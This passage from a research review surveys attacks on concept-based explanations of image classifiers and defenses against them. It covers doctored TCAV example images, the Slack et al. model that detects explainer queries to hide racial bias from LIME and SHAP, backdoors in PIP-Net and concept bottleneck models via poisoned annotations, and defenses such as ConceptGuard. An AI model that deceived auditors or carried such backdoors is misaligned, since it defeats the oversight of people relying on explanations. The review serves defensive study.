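Dissimilar classes didn't always make labels more stable, either. After ten concept flips, the ordinary DenseNet changed 35.5% of its labels with dissimilar classes and 14.1% with similar ones.

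Adding concepts had no consistent effect. With 18, 27 and 36 concepts, ten flips changed 5.7%, 9.3% and 3.1% of the CBM's labels. The figures for the ordinary network, which doesn't use concepts, were almost the same (5.8%, 9.4% and 2.7%), so most of the variation must come from the generated pictures. Ten flips also change more than half of an 18-concept list but only 28% of a 36-concept list.

Rasheed and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern when they added digit concepts such as closed loops. The joint CBM did no better than the ordinary network under attack until they had added four concepts. Its accuracy then improved sharply, but fluctuated as they added more.

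### Whether the earlier studies conflict

Zhang and colleagues are partly right that earlier studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. Rasheed and colleagues tried to change the label, while Sinha and colleagues tried to change the concepts and keep the label the same. An attack can change a CBM's concepts without changing its label, so both results can be true. An ordinary network has no named concepts to attack, so the concept attacks can't show whether adding a concept layer makes labels less robust.

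But different measures don't fully explain the mixed results. In tests on bird images, Rasheed and colleagues used the same measure and the same type of attack throughout, and which model did better still depended on the attack budget and on whether the models were adversarially trained.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the task matters because it affects which model has the larger certified concept radius. At ρ = 0.1 with ten similar classes, the radius was 0.83 flips for the ordinary network and 0.91 for the CBM. With ten dissimilar classes, it was 0.96 for the ordinary network and 0.90 for the CBM. These differences are less than a tenth of a flip. At ρ = 0.2, the CBM no longer had an advantage with similar classes.

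They also didn't repeat either earlier experiment. They used generated pictures, didn't attack pixels, and tested only post-hoc CBMs with frozen backbones, meaning the underlying network didn't change when they added the concept layer. They acknowledge these limits and say their results can't replace pixel-level tests. The frozen backbone matters most for the dispute because both models use the same features and differ only in the layers on top. If learning concepts makes g itself more robust, as Rasheed and colleagues believe, this comparison can't detect it.

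How a model computes its label from the concepts also affects its robustness. On digits and faces, Chen and Zhao found that both versions of their neural probabilistic circuit kept more labels under PGD than an ordinary CBM did, but they didn't include a network without concepts in the comparison.

So far, there is little reason to add a concept layer as a defence. The clearest evidence for it is the sequential CBM's lead on birds, but that lead appeared only at certain small budgets, under an attack of unknown strength, and disappeared after adversarial training.

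## Experiments that tamper with the examples defining a concept

TCAV defines a concept with a few dozen example pictures, and every score for that concept depends on them. An attack on these pictures spoils every explanation that uses the concept, for any class and for everyone who shares the set, whereas an attack on an input spoils only that input's explanation. The attacker doesn't have to change the model or the pictures it classifies. For these reasons, Brown and Kvinge (2022) call the example set a single point of failure in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*.

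An attacker may want to discredit a sound model. Making "red" look unimportant to a stop sign classifier, or "blue sky" look important, could persuade the classifier's owner to stop using it. A company could also use the attack to hide a flaw in its own model.

### How the attack changes the CAV

Brown and Kvinge call their method token pushing, because they refer to the example pictures as tokens. The attacker picks a point μ in one layer of the network and uses PGD to move each example x_i towards it:

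minimise ‖h(x_i + δ_i) − μ‖

subject to no pixel changing by more than ε

In the untargeted version, μ is the average activation of unrelated pictures, so the examples no longer represent their concept. In the targeted version, μ is the average activation of another concept's examples. The attacker needs access to the model or a substitute, and must be able to alter the examples before or after the user collects them.

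The simplest kind of CAV shows what this does. Let v be the average activation of the concept examples, m_C, minus that of the random pictures, m_N. If the attack moves m_C a fraction t of the way to μ, the new vector is

v′ = (1 − t)(m_C − m_N) + t(μ − m_N)

In a targeted attack, the second bracket is the other concept's own CAV, so v turns towards it. For example, in a layer with two units, random pictures might average (0, 0), corgis (1, 0) and honeycomb textures (0, 1). If the gradient of the "honeycomb" class score is (−0.2, 1), the sensitivity S to "corgi" is −0.2. With t = 0.3, v′ is (0.7, 0.3) and S is 0.16, so the corgi concept now appears to raise the honeycomb score. S becomes positive once t exceeds one sixth.

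In the untargeted attack, if the unrelated pictures have the same average as the random ones, the second bracket is zero and v′ = (1 − t)v, so the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. The average of S falls, but the sign of S stays the same for every picture, so the ordinary TCAV score doesn't change.

This matters because Brown and Kvinge mostly report the average of S, which they call the TCAV magnitude, rather than the share of pictures with a positive S. They computed v with a trained linear classifier, which can react differently. When the two groups of points move closer together, the classifier often needs larger weights to separate them, and accidental differences between the pictures have more influence on the boundary, so v turns as well. The magnitudes alone can't show how much of a fall comes from turning and how much from shrinking.

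### Stripes, scales and corgis

The main tests used InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet, with 40 example pictures per concept. The budget was ε = 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PGD took 20 steps. The unrelated pictures used to set μ were 1,000 random ImageNet images. For each clean and attacked example set, Brown and Kvinge computed the CAV 70 times, each time against a different set of 50 random images.

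The table gives the magnitude for "striped" and the class "zebra" in four layers, from earlier to later.

| Striped pictures | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Attacked at mixed3a | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Attacked at mixed3b | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Attacks aimed at other layers gave similar results, and no attacked score in any of the four layers was above 0.44. The attacker doesn't need to know which layer the user will examine. The attack on mixed3b did more damage in mixed3a and mixed4a than in mixed3b.

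In most cases "striped" lost more than half of its measured influence, but all the average scores in the table are still positive after the attack, so they aren't evidence that stripes count against "zebra". The margins of error, at most 0.10 for the attacked scores, come from the 70 random sets, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with different striped pictures.

"Scaly" also lost importance for four classes of snake, by an amount that depended on the class and the layer. For green snakes, the score fell only slightly in mixed3b and much further in mixed4a. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that, even without an attack, adjacent layers of one network often give inconsistent importance scores for the same concept. So a user who sees such a pattern has no clear reason to suspect tampering. Brown and Kvinge also attacked bill shapes and the colour red in a ResNet-18 trained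 on birds, and the scores for Brewer's blackbird changed substantially.

The targeted tests pushed pictures of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures towards the centre of a honeycomb texture. All three concepts then scored higher for the class "honeycomb". A user would conclude that the network uses the corgi concept to identify honeycombs.

#### Pictures generated from the CAV

The same doctored examples also disrupt faceted feature visualization, a method that generates a picture to show what one unit of a network responds to. The method starts from noise and adjusts the picture x to maximise

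a(x) + v · (h(x) ⊙ ∇a(x))

where a is the unit's activation, ∇a is its gradient with respect to the layer's activations, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second term steers the picture towards the concept. With a "striped" CAV, the result should show the striped things that activate the unit.

Brown and Kvinge generated such pictures for every channel in the four layers and compared the sets with a variant of the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how differently another network responds to two sets of pictures. Two runs with different clean examples, which give a baseline for variation without an attack, were 0.26 apart. The run with attacked examples was 1.39 and 1.34 away from them, roughly five times as far. The distance doesn't show how the pictures changed, but in the published examples the stripes and dots are no longer recognisable.

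Kim and colleagues had proposed using DeepDream, another way of generating pictures, to visualise a CAV and confirm that it represents its concept. Brown and Kvinge found that attacked CAVs for "striped", "honeycombed" and "scaly" still produced pictures resembling the originals, apart from unnatural colours. They conclude that looking at such pictures isn't an effective defence. The resemblance also suggests that the attacked vectors kept part of their original direction, which is consistent with their scores falling but staying positive.

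#### Transfer and noise

An attacker may not have the user's model, so Brown and Kvinge built perturbations on InceptionV1 and used the perturbed stripe images to explain two other networks, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. The "zebra" score fell significantly in all three MobileNetV2 layers they tested and in every transformer block they tested except block 4, out of five. However, they write in the figure caption that no block remained sensitive to stripes. They describe the transfer as moderate, and they tested it on only one pair of concept and class.

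They also conclude from the effect of Gaussian noise that concept methods are brittle even without an attacker. In the table, noise lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62 in mixed3b, but by only 0.08 in mixed3a and by 0.02 or less in the two later layers. For TCAV, the evidence therefore comes mostly from one layer. The attack lowered the score far more than noise did in every layer.

### The pictures without the concept

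Brown and Kvinge left the non-concept examples unattacked and list them among the inputs that deserve a test. *Concept activation vectors* explains why they matter, using a common description of three ways to compute a CAV:

- PatternCAV is the difference of averages, m_C − m_N.
- FastCAV is m_C minus the average of all the examples together.
- Ridge regression fits a linear function that should give 1 for concept examples and −1 for the others, with a penalty λ on large weights.

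With n_C concept examples and n_N others, simple algebra gives

FastCAV = n_N / (n_C + n_N) · PatternCAV

The two vectors always point in the same direction, so they give the same TCAV score. With equal numbers of examples and a large λ, ridge regression gives approximately half of PatternCAV, which points in almost the same direction. Switching between these methods therefore does not protect against doctored examples.

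The paper then treats the examples as random draws, which makes the CAV random too. If the concept and non-concept activations have true averages μ_C and μ_N and covariances Σ_C and Σ_N, PatternCAV has

average μ_C − μ_N

covariance Σ_C / n_C + Σ_N / n_N

The non-concept average affects the CAV as much as the concept average does. Collecting more pictures reduces the covariance but doesn't correct a badly chosen μ_N. In one of the paper's experiments, the concept is "blue" and the non-concept examples are pure noise, so everything that distinguishes a photograph from noise can enter the CAV along with the colour.

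An attacker could exploit this without altering any pictures. Suppose a layer has one unit for blue and one for sky, and the blue-feather pictures average (0.8, 0.6) because many of them show sky. Against outdoor pictures averaging (0.1, 0.6), the CAV is (0.7, 0). Against indoor pictures averaging (0.1, 0), it is (0.7, 0.6). If the score for "Clark's nutcracker" has the gradient (−0.3, 0.5), the sensitivity to "blue feathers" is −0.21 with the outdoor pictures and 0.09 with the indoor ones, so switching between two sets of genuine pictures reverses the conclusion.

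#### The attack on the vector itself

The experiment in *Concept activation vectors* takes a shortcut. It leaves the pictures alone and searches for a vector v that gives the attacker's preferred signs. For each class k, the attacker names a sign s_k to avoid, either 1 or −1, and minimises the number of pictures for which

s_k · (h(x) · v) > 0

The attack replaces the count with a smooth function that gradient methods can lower. It was tested on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. When the attacker chooses a different combination of signs, the histograms of S for three classes shift, and the TCAV scores change with them. The paper gives no success rates.

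The formula contains the activations h(x), but S depends on the gradient of the class score, so the attack controls S only indirectly. The histograms don't show how well an attack aimed directly at S would work.

An attack that chose the concept vector v directly would be easy. If the gradients for a group of pictures are linearly independent, some v gives each picture whatever value of S the attacker wants. Independence is possible whenever the layer has at least as many units as there are pictures, and large layers have thousands, so it is not surprising that a misleading vector exists. An attacker who can only supply examples has a harder task, because they must find plausible pictures that produce that vector. The objective also doesn't require v to separate concept pictures from others, so testing v as a classifier on new pictures might expose the attack. The paper presents the attack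 as a worst case and leaves a general study of robustness to later work.

### Scores that change without an attacker

Honest users can also get conflicting results, because each run draws new random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give the example of a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, for a fixed set of concept examples and under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV falls in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures, so ten times as many pictures give about a tenth of the variance. They find the same pattern in experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-text models.

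The TCAV score often doesn't settle down in the same way. In most of their experiments, its variance stayed roughly constant as N grew. They trace this mainly to borderline pictures, whose S is close to zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show the reason with a simple model. For one picture, let the measured S follow a normal distribution around a true value μ with variance σ²/N. The probability of a positive vote is then

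p = Φ(√N · μ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If μ is clearly positive, p approaches 1 as N grows. If μ is zero, p is 0.5 for every N, so the vote remains a coin toss however precisely the user measures v.

The two groups agree on the cause but recommend different remedies. Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting a fixed supply of random pictures into s sets and averaging the s scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller sets make each CAV less accurate. For a picture with μ/σ = 0.1 and 100 examples, a single run gives a positive vote with probability Φ(1), or 0.84. With four sets of 25, each vote is positive with probability Φ(0.5), or 0.69. Averaging makes the result steadier but moves it towards 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect.

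They propose using all the pictures for one CAV and replacing the yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), so that a picture with S near zero counts as about half a vote. With α = √N/σ, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if the model holds and all values of μ were equally likely beforehand. Another value of α gives the same average as the split method, with no larger variance. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Wenkmann and Garreau were comparing ways to use the yes-or-no vote.

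Neither remedy deals with tampering. A doctored set changes the value around which S varies, so measuring S more precisely makes the user more confident of the wrong answer. The same caution applies to what *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) calls Robust TCAV, which uses the difference of averages. Averaging reduces the effect of noise in the examples because errors in different pictures partly cancel, but the perturbations in a token-pushing attack don't cancel because they all push toward the same point.

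#### Adversarial CAV

Soni and colleagues reported a related instability in 2020. They found that the recall of the CAV's linear classifier, the share of concept-containing pictures it recognises, varied widely with the random seed and could be very low. For the concept "fins" in the VGG16 network, the classifier recognised only 18.35% of the pictures of tiger sharks and great white sharks.

A TCAV score depends only on the direction of the boundary between the two groups, but recall also depends on where the boundary lies. Moving the boundary towards the concept examples without turning it therefore lowers recall and leaves every TCAV score unchanged.

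Soni and colleagues' remedy, Adversarial CAV, adds small adversarial perturbations to the concept examples during training, which widens the gap between these examples and the random ones. Recall for the sharks rose to 76.83%, but recall alone doesn't show that the classifier improved, because a classifier that detected fins in every picture would have 100% recall. They also proposed an orthogonal version, which Wenkmann and Garreau describe as separating the concept and non-concept directions further.

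Despite its name, the method has little evidence behind it as a defence. Recall and its variation between seeds don't measure how well it handles doctored examples. It could plausibly help. If every pixel of a doctored picture is within ε of the original, a classifier that correctly handles every change of that size to the doctored picture must also recognise the original. But many different boundaries meet this condition, so v could still point the wrong way. A fair test would run token pushing against Adversarial CAV, with an attacker who knows how the method works, and compare the resulting TCAV scores with those from clean examples.

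### What safeguards would catch

A digital signature on the example set is the most direct protection. The person who collects the pictures signs the files, and users check the signature before computing a CAV. The check fails if a single pixel has changed. This catches tampering in storage or in transit, but not pictures that an attacker doctored before they were signed. Brown and Kvinge's attacker may have access at either point, and a user who gathers examples from a search engine has no trusted signer. A signature also can't reveal a misleading selection of genuine pictures. To be useful, it has to cover the non-concept examples too, and a record of how the collector chose them.

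Repeating the analysis with new random pictures catches results that depend on one lucky or doctored random set, as long as the attacker doesn't control the pool the pictures come from. It can't catch doctored concept examples, because they stay the same in every run. Brown and Kvinge's attack still worked on average over 70 random sets.

Redrawing the concept examples would be more informative. A user could collect "striped" pictures from several independent sources, compute a CAV from each, and look for one that differs from the rest. An attacker would then have to tamper with most of the sources. False alarms are likely, though, because untampered datasets gave very different vectors for the same concept in earlier work cited by Wenkmann and Garreau.

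Significance tests guard against chance, and tampering isn't chance. Suppose doctored examples raise a neutral concept's average TCAV score from 0.5 to 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. The t statistic is

t = (0.55 − 0.5) / (0.2 / √s)

which is 0.8 for 10 runs and 5.6 for 500. Repeating the analysis more often makes the false effect look more certain. An untargeted attack abuses the test in the other direction. If the score for "striped" no longer differs from that of random pictures, a careful user will discard a concept that the model relies on.

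A statistically significant TCAV score is weak evidence even when no one has tampered with the examples. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 classifiers to detect one known skin feature each, so that the right explanation was known in advance. TCAV passed if it ranked that feature highest, with a significant score, in at least six of eight settings, and it did so for 11 of the 16 classifiers. They also trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, which removes any real link between concepts and classes. Its largest TCAV effect was still 0.83 times the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. This comparison involves only one shuffled classifier, but it shows that a sizeable score may mean very little.

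Such classifiers could also help check an example set. If a network trained to recognise stripes gets a low score for "striped", something is wrong with the examples or the method. Brown and Kvinge's transfer results suggest that doctored pictures would often fail this check, although an attacker could look for perturbations that affect only the user's model. Unaltered examples failed in 5 of 16 cases, so a single failure would be poor evidence of an attack. Users would have to compare the suspect set with a trusted one on the same classifier.

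The same precautions apply if someone uses TCAV to detect attacks on inputs, as Kim and colleagues suggest, because anyone who can tamper with the concept examples may also be able to prevent it from detecting those attacks.

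## Experiments that tamper with the model or its training data

A company that wants to hide a flaw in its model can design the model so that its explanations mislead, without doctoring the pictures that define a concept. For instance, a lender whose model relies on gender could make income look like the deciding factor.

### A model that recognises the explainer

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, gave an early demonstration. LIME and SHAP are explanation methods that need only to query a model. To explain a decision, they make many altered copies x′ of the input, collect the model's answers e(x′), and look for a simple linear function l that keeps

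Σ π(x′) · (e(x′) − l(x′))²

small, where π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original. The weights of l are the explanation.

The altered copies rarely look like real data. The LIME copies in these experiments had random noise in every feature, which can turn a yes-or-no entry into 0.37. Slack and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real records from altered ones and used it to combine two models:

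e(x) = biased(x) if x looks like a real record

e(x) = harmless(x) otherwise

Real people get the biased decision, while l describes the harmless model, which answers most of the queries.

One test used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased model predicted that every African-American defendant would reoffend and that nobody else would. The harmless model used one or two invented features unrelated to race. The other tests used data on crime in US communities and on German loan applicants. Slack and colleagues report that the explanations didn't show race or gender as important for any test record.

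The trick depends on recognising the queries, because the model would apply its biased rule to any altered copies that looked like real records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja published a way to protect such explanation methods in 2022, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another, aimed at this attack.

TCAV could have a similar weakness. Close-ups of striped textures look unlike the photographs that a bird classifier normally receives. A tampered network could recognise these close-ups and give them misleading activations, which would change the CAV without changing how the network labels birds.

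### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attacked prototype networks, which explain a picture's label by showing which of its parts resemble parts of training pictures. The network stores vectors called prototypes, each taken from a patch of a training picture. It measures how similar the patches of a new picture are to each prototype and computes the label from these similarities.

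In the first attack, the owner of a bird classifier called ProtoViT replaces every prototype with the most similar vector from a collection of car photographs, then retrains the last layer. The most accurate of three versions labelled 87.2% of birds correctly before the swap and 85.7% after. The smallest version's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. One altered model identified a least auklet mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

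The network's computation may have changed little, since each new vector was the closest available match for the old one. The attack mostly changed the picture shown with each vector. Anyone would notice a picture of a car, but the researchers also used 2,044 photographs of birds from 13 species missing from the training data. That swap would be much harder to spot, and it lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points.

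The second attack hid a backdoor in PIP-Net, another prototype network, which classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The attacker retrained the model so that a small patch in a corner of the picture flipped the label. In the "disguising" version, an extra loss term kept the internal representation of the patched picture close to that of the clean one. The "red herring" version dropped this term, so the explanation could change completely and show false evidence for the new label.

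| Attack on PIP-Net | Labels flipped: skin | Labels flipped: X-rays | Largest loss of accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | 82–91% | 75–84% | 5.3 points |
| Red herring | 89–97% | 78–96% | 6.4 points |

The ranges cover three underlying networks. These success rates measure how often the label flipped, not whether the patch was hidden. The evidence for concealment consists of selected examples and a distance between representations, which the patch increased by a factor of only 1.3 on average in the disguising attack. In some of the failures, the explanation pointed directly to the patch.

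PIP-Net computes its label from the prototypes, so the explanation must change at least slightly when the label changes. In the best-disguised example, one plausible new prototype was enough to change the label. Inspecting all the model's prototypes in advance wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because the pictures that illustrate them contain no patches.

### Whether labelled concepts protect a bottleneck

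Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering CBMs for applications where security matters. They argue that a CBM has no stored example pictures to swap, because it learns its concepts from labels. They also argue that a backdoor should be easier to discover in a CBM than with a heat map, because a person can compare a named concept with the picture. They ran no attacks on CBMs to test these arguments.

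The first reason is right about swapping pictures but doesn't rule out other ways of falsifying the explanation. Their attacker has full access to the model, and such an attacker can retrain a CBM or edit it after training. Suppose a lender's CBM scores applicants on "high income" (i) and "male" (m) and grants a loan if

2i + 0.2m − 1

is positive. The lender replaces the income score with i′ = i + 0.1m and computes

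2i′ + 0 · m − 1

Every decision stays the same, but gender now has a weight of zero. The only sign of the change is that men's income scores are 0.1 too high. More generally, if c is the list of concept scores and W holds the weights, the owner can report Mc instead of c and use WM⁻¹ instead of W, for any invertible matrix M. Two models can therefore make the same predictions but give different explanations. Training on concept labels prevents this only if someone other than the owner checks the concept scores against those labels.

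Something similar happens by accident in concept leakage, where concept scores carry information unrelated to the concept. Sinha and Zhang describe this problem and cite a 2021 study that found a lot of it after joint training.

### Backdoors made of concepts

Baniecki and Biecek also write that there was no work on backdoor attacks against CBMs. In fact, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, had already described one, called CAT. The attacker tampers with part of the training data, leaving the photographs alone:

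1. Pick a target class and fit a simple classifier that predicts it from the annotated concepts. The concepts with the smallest weights become the trigger.
2. Set all the trigger concepts to "present" if most concepts in the data are absent, and to "absent" if most are present.
3. Write these values into the annotations of randomly chosen examples from other classes, and change their labels to the target class.

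A stronger version, CAT+, builds the trigger one concept at a time and always adds the value most strongly associated with the target class.

The trigger consisted of 20 of the 116 concepts for birds and 17 of the 85 for a dataset of 50 kinds of animal. The attack succeeds if the model gives the target label to a picture from another class when the trigger is present. Without an attack, the models were 80.7% accurate on birds and 84.7% on animals.

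| Data | Share of training data poisoned | Accuracy without trigger: CAT | Accuracy without trigger: CAT+ | Success: CAT | Success: CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2% | 80.4% | 80.3% | 24% | 78% |
| Birds | 5% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 36% | 88% |
| Birds | 10% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 59% | 93% |
| Animals | 2% | 83.0% | 82.9% | 31% | 25% |
| Animals | 5% | 80.9% | 80.6% | 50% | 45% |
| Animals | 10% | 76.1% | 77.0% | 65% | 65% |

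The bird results look so high because of the target species. Lai and colleagues repeated the test at 10% poisoning with 50 targets, and the success rate of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% to 95%. The species in the table had the second-highest rate. The average success rate across all 50 targets was 34% for CAT+ and 31% for CAT, so the large advantage of CAT+ in the table is not typical.

#### What the attacker has to control

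These figures assume an attacker who can change annotations and labels during training. In the main tests, the attacker also wrote the trigger directly into the concept list after the model had processed the image. An attacker with this much access could change many labels without a backdoor.

A more realistic attacker can only supply a picture, which must make the concept network g output the trigger. Lai and colleagues built a first version of a network that alters pictures to do this. It produced the trigger 72% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 53% of cases, compared with 59% when they wrote the trigger in directly. They acknowledge that the altered pictures need to look more like the originals. Sinha and colleagues' pixel attacks suggest that smaller changes might be enough, since they also changed many concepts at once.

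#### Whether anyone would notice

Lai and colleagues asked three computer vision experts which of 60 concept lists contained a trigger. Half the lists did, and the experts were right 48% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4 Vision, an early language model that accepts images, also received the pictures and was right 43% to 48% of the time. The test is small, but it counts against the second reason for trusting CBMs. Annotations in the bird data are noisy, and 20 unusual values among 116 are harder to spot than one might expect.

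The poisoned training data would be far easier to recognise, because the attack gives every poisoned example the same label. With 200 species and 10% poisoning, the added examples outnumber those of an average species by 20 to 1, so counting the labels would expose the target. Even at 2%, the ratio is 4 to 1. An attacker could avoid this by poisoning only examples that already belong to the target class, but Lai and colleagues concentrate on the version that changes labels.

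They also tried Neural Cleanse, a standard tool that checks each class for a small image pattern that makes the model assign pictures to it. The tool missed the target species and flagged two others. That is understandable, because this backdoor has no fixed image pattern.

A backdoor could also use a concept that is present in the picture as its trigger. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an attack on models that write captions. A small classifier scores each training picture for a concept such as "surfboard", and the attacker poisons the captions of pictures that score above a threshold. The trained model then produces poisoned captions for pictures that contain a surfboard. In a CBM with a surfboard concept, a backdoor of this kind would make only the label wrong. The concept list would still match the picture, so comparing the two would not reveal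 the attack.

### ConceptGuard

In *Guarding the Gate*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed ConceptGuard, a defence against their own attack. It groups concepts with similar names, trains a separate classifier on each group, and combines the classifiers' predictions by vote. This is meant to ensure that a trigger in one group can corrupt only one vote.

With 5% poisoning and four groups, the defence cut CAT's success rate on birds from 45% to 12% and CAT+'s from 90% to 17%. With six groups, it cut CAT's success rate on animals from 48% to 14% and CAT+'s from 64% to 9%. But the result depends heavily on the number of groups. On animals, CAT still had a 49% success rate with four groups and CAT+ had 68% with five, both higher than without the defence. Ten groups worked more consistently, with attack success rates between 4% and 19%.

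Lai and colleagues also offer a proof. Suppose N_y classifiers vote for the winning label and N_r for the runner-up. A corrupted classifier can take a vote from the first and give it to the second, which narrows the lead by two. Apart from ties, the label is therefore safe from a trigger of t concepts if

t ≤ (N_y − N_r) / 2

Even a unanimous vote guarantees safety only against triggers of up to two concepts when there are four groups, or up to three when there are six. The triggers in the experiments had 20 and 17 concepts, so the proof does not cover the measured results.

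The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that a group without trigger concepts trains on clean data. The attack changes labels as well as concepts, so a crow relabelled as the target species keeps its wrong label in every group. The guarantee would need a separate argument that these wrong labels don't change any votes.

Another approach is to check the training data with a model the attacker doesn't control. In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained model of images and text to measure how well each picture fits its label or caption. They report strong detection of ordinary data poisoning. CAT should leave the same kind of mismatch, but it is harder for an outside model to tell bird species apart or check 116 small attributes than to spot a wrongly labelled aeroplane.

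### When the explainer and the user want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as an engineer using TCAV to debug her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining why it refused a loan. The applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, and the bank would rather not provide any.

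Their objection to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes for a finished model, is that different methods and settings explain the same decision differently, and there is no true explanation to compare them with. A provider can therefore choose an explanation that nobody can contest, without an elaborate trick like that of Slack and colleagues. With TCAV, choosing the pictures that lack the concept already gives a provider this kind of freedom.

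A CBM avoids part of this objection because its label does depend on the listed scores. The lender in the example above could still choose among many combinations of scores and weights that lead to the same decisions. However, annotated data can show that a concept score is wrong, while importance scores usually have no comparable check.

One reply is that outsiders who can examine the model themselves are in a different position, because they can choose the explanation method, its settings and the test data. How much this helps depends on the kind of access. The regulators in Slack and colleagues' scenario could query the model, but LIME and SHAP still misled them. They could have uncovered the bias without any explanations by submitting real records and counting the predictions by race, since the model would have marked all African-American defendants, and only them, as high-risk.

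Querying a CBM with enough independently annotated pictures would similarly expose the lender's inflated income scores. Backdoors are harder to find, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. An examiner would need the training data, where CAT leaves a surplus of labels, or some way to search for triggers. An examiner who had only PIP-Net's full weights and a large set of clean X-rays would not know which patch to try.

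## What ordinary attacks do to a network's internal concepts

An attack that targets only the label may be detectable from the network's concepts if it changes them too. Sinha and colleagues' baseline stopped too early to show whether this happens, but other studies run full attacks on the label and then examine the network's layers.

### Attributes that follow the wrong label

In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) attacked a ResNet-152 with iterative FGSM. They passed the network's features, before and after the attack, to a linear map that predicts human-readable attributes. In one example, a painted bunting had a "red belly" and a "blue head". After the attack, the network labelled it a herring gull, and the map predicted a "white belly" and a "white head". *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (2019) reports such shifts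 for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

The design makes this result likely. The map learned the typical attributes of each class, as with Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels, not those visible in individual pictures. If the features move towards "herring gull", the map also predicts a white belly, even if the network has no separate representation of bellies.

Even so, the predicted attributes didn't always change to match the wrong label. With ε = 0.01, the network's accuracy on birds fell from 81% to 31%. A second classifier, which picked the species whose attributes were closest to the predicted ones, lost only about 20 points and was right for about 57% of pictures. So for at least a quarter of the bird pictures, the attributes still pointed to the right species when the network's label was wrong. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, both classifiers lost 20 to 23 points.

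Gulshad and colleagues conclude that attributes have to change more for birds than for animals. On birds, the attributes moved about the distance between the two classes' typical attributes, and on animals they moved less than that distance. But bird species have similar attributes, so a modest shift can cover the distance between two of them.

### How the disturbance grows with depth

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) studied five networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50) without choosing the concepts in advance. They used 50 pictures from each of eight classes: taxi, fire truck, garbage truck, pickup truck, horse, zebra, orange and banana. On every network, they used each of three gradient attacks to push every picture towards each of the other seven classes, which gave 42,000 attacked pictures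 in total.

Two of the attacks, PGD and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), are practically the same in the paper's definitions, because both limit each pixel to within ε of its original value in the same way. Their nearly identical results so count as one piece of evidence. The third attack, Carlini–Wagner (C&W), keeps its changes to a minimum. The researchers also made 400 pictures with a ready-made patch, a visible sticker designed to make networks classify an image as a banana.

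They compared each network's activations for the clean and attacked pictures in four layers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In all five networks, the similarity fell faster in deeper layers. For BIM and PGD, it dropped to nearly 0.2 in the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNetV3. C&W caused a smaller drop. The patch disturbed the first layers about as much as PGD did, but by the last layer its effect was similar to C&W's.

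Some decline with depth is unavoidable. The attacked picture looks almost the same as the original, so the similarity starts near 1, but by the end the activations must differ enough to produce another label. The similarity can also fall faster in deeper layers even if they amplify the disturbance no more than earlier ones do. For example, if the disturbance is perpendicular to the original activations and 0.3 times as long, and each stage of the network doubles this ratio, the similarity falls from 0.96 to 0.86, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.20. Mikriukov and colleagues don't report how similar a clean fire truck is to a clean taxi in the last layer, which would also help in interpreting the decline.

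### Concepts found by factorisation

To find concepts, the researchers factorised the activations of one deep layer in each network. A layer divides the picture into a grid, and each cell of the grid has one value per channel. Factorisation approximates all these values as

A ≈ WM

where each row of A holds the values of one cell, each row of M is a concept, and W records how much of each concept a cell contains. For example, if the concepts are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0), a cell with the values (2, 1, 4) contains two units of the first and one of the second. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers, so concepts can only add to one another.

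A "concept" here is a recurring pattern of channel values. People look at where each pattern is active and try to recognise what it represents, but it need not match anything a person would name.

One of ResNet18's concepts for fire trucks seemed to represent the windscreen. After BIM made the network classify the fire trucks as taxis, this concept covered different parts of the pictures. The concept for the bottom of the cabin fell from first to third in importance, and a new concept appeared that the researchers couldn't interpret. When they factorised the patch-attacked pictures, the banana patch appeared as a separate concept.

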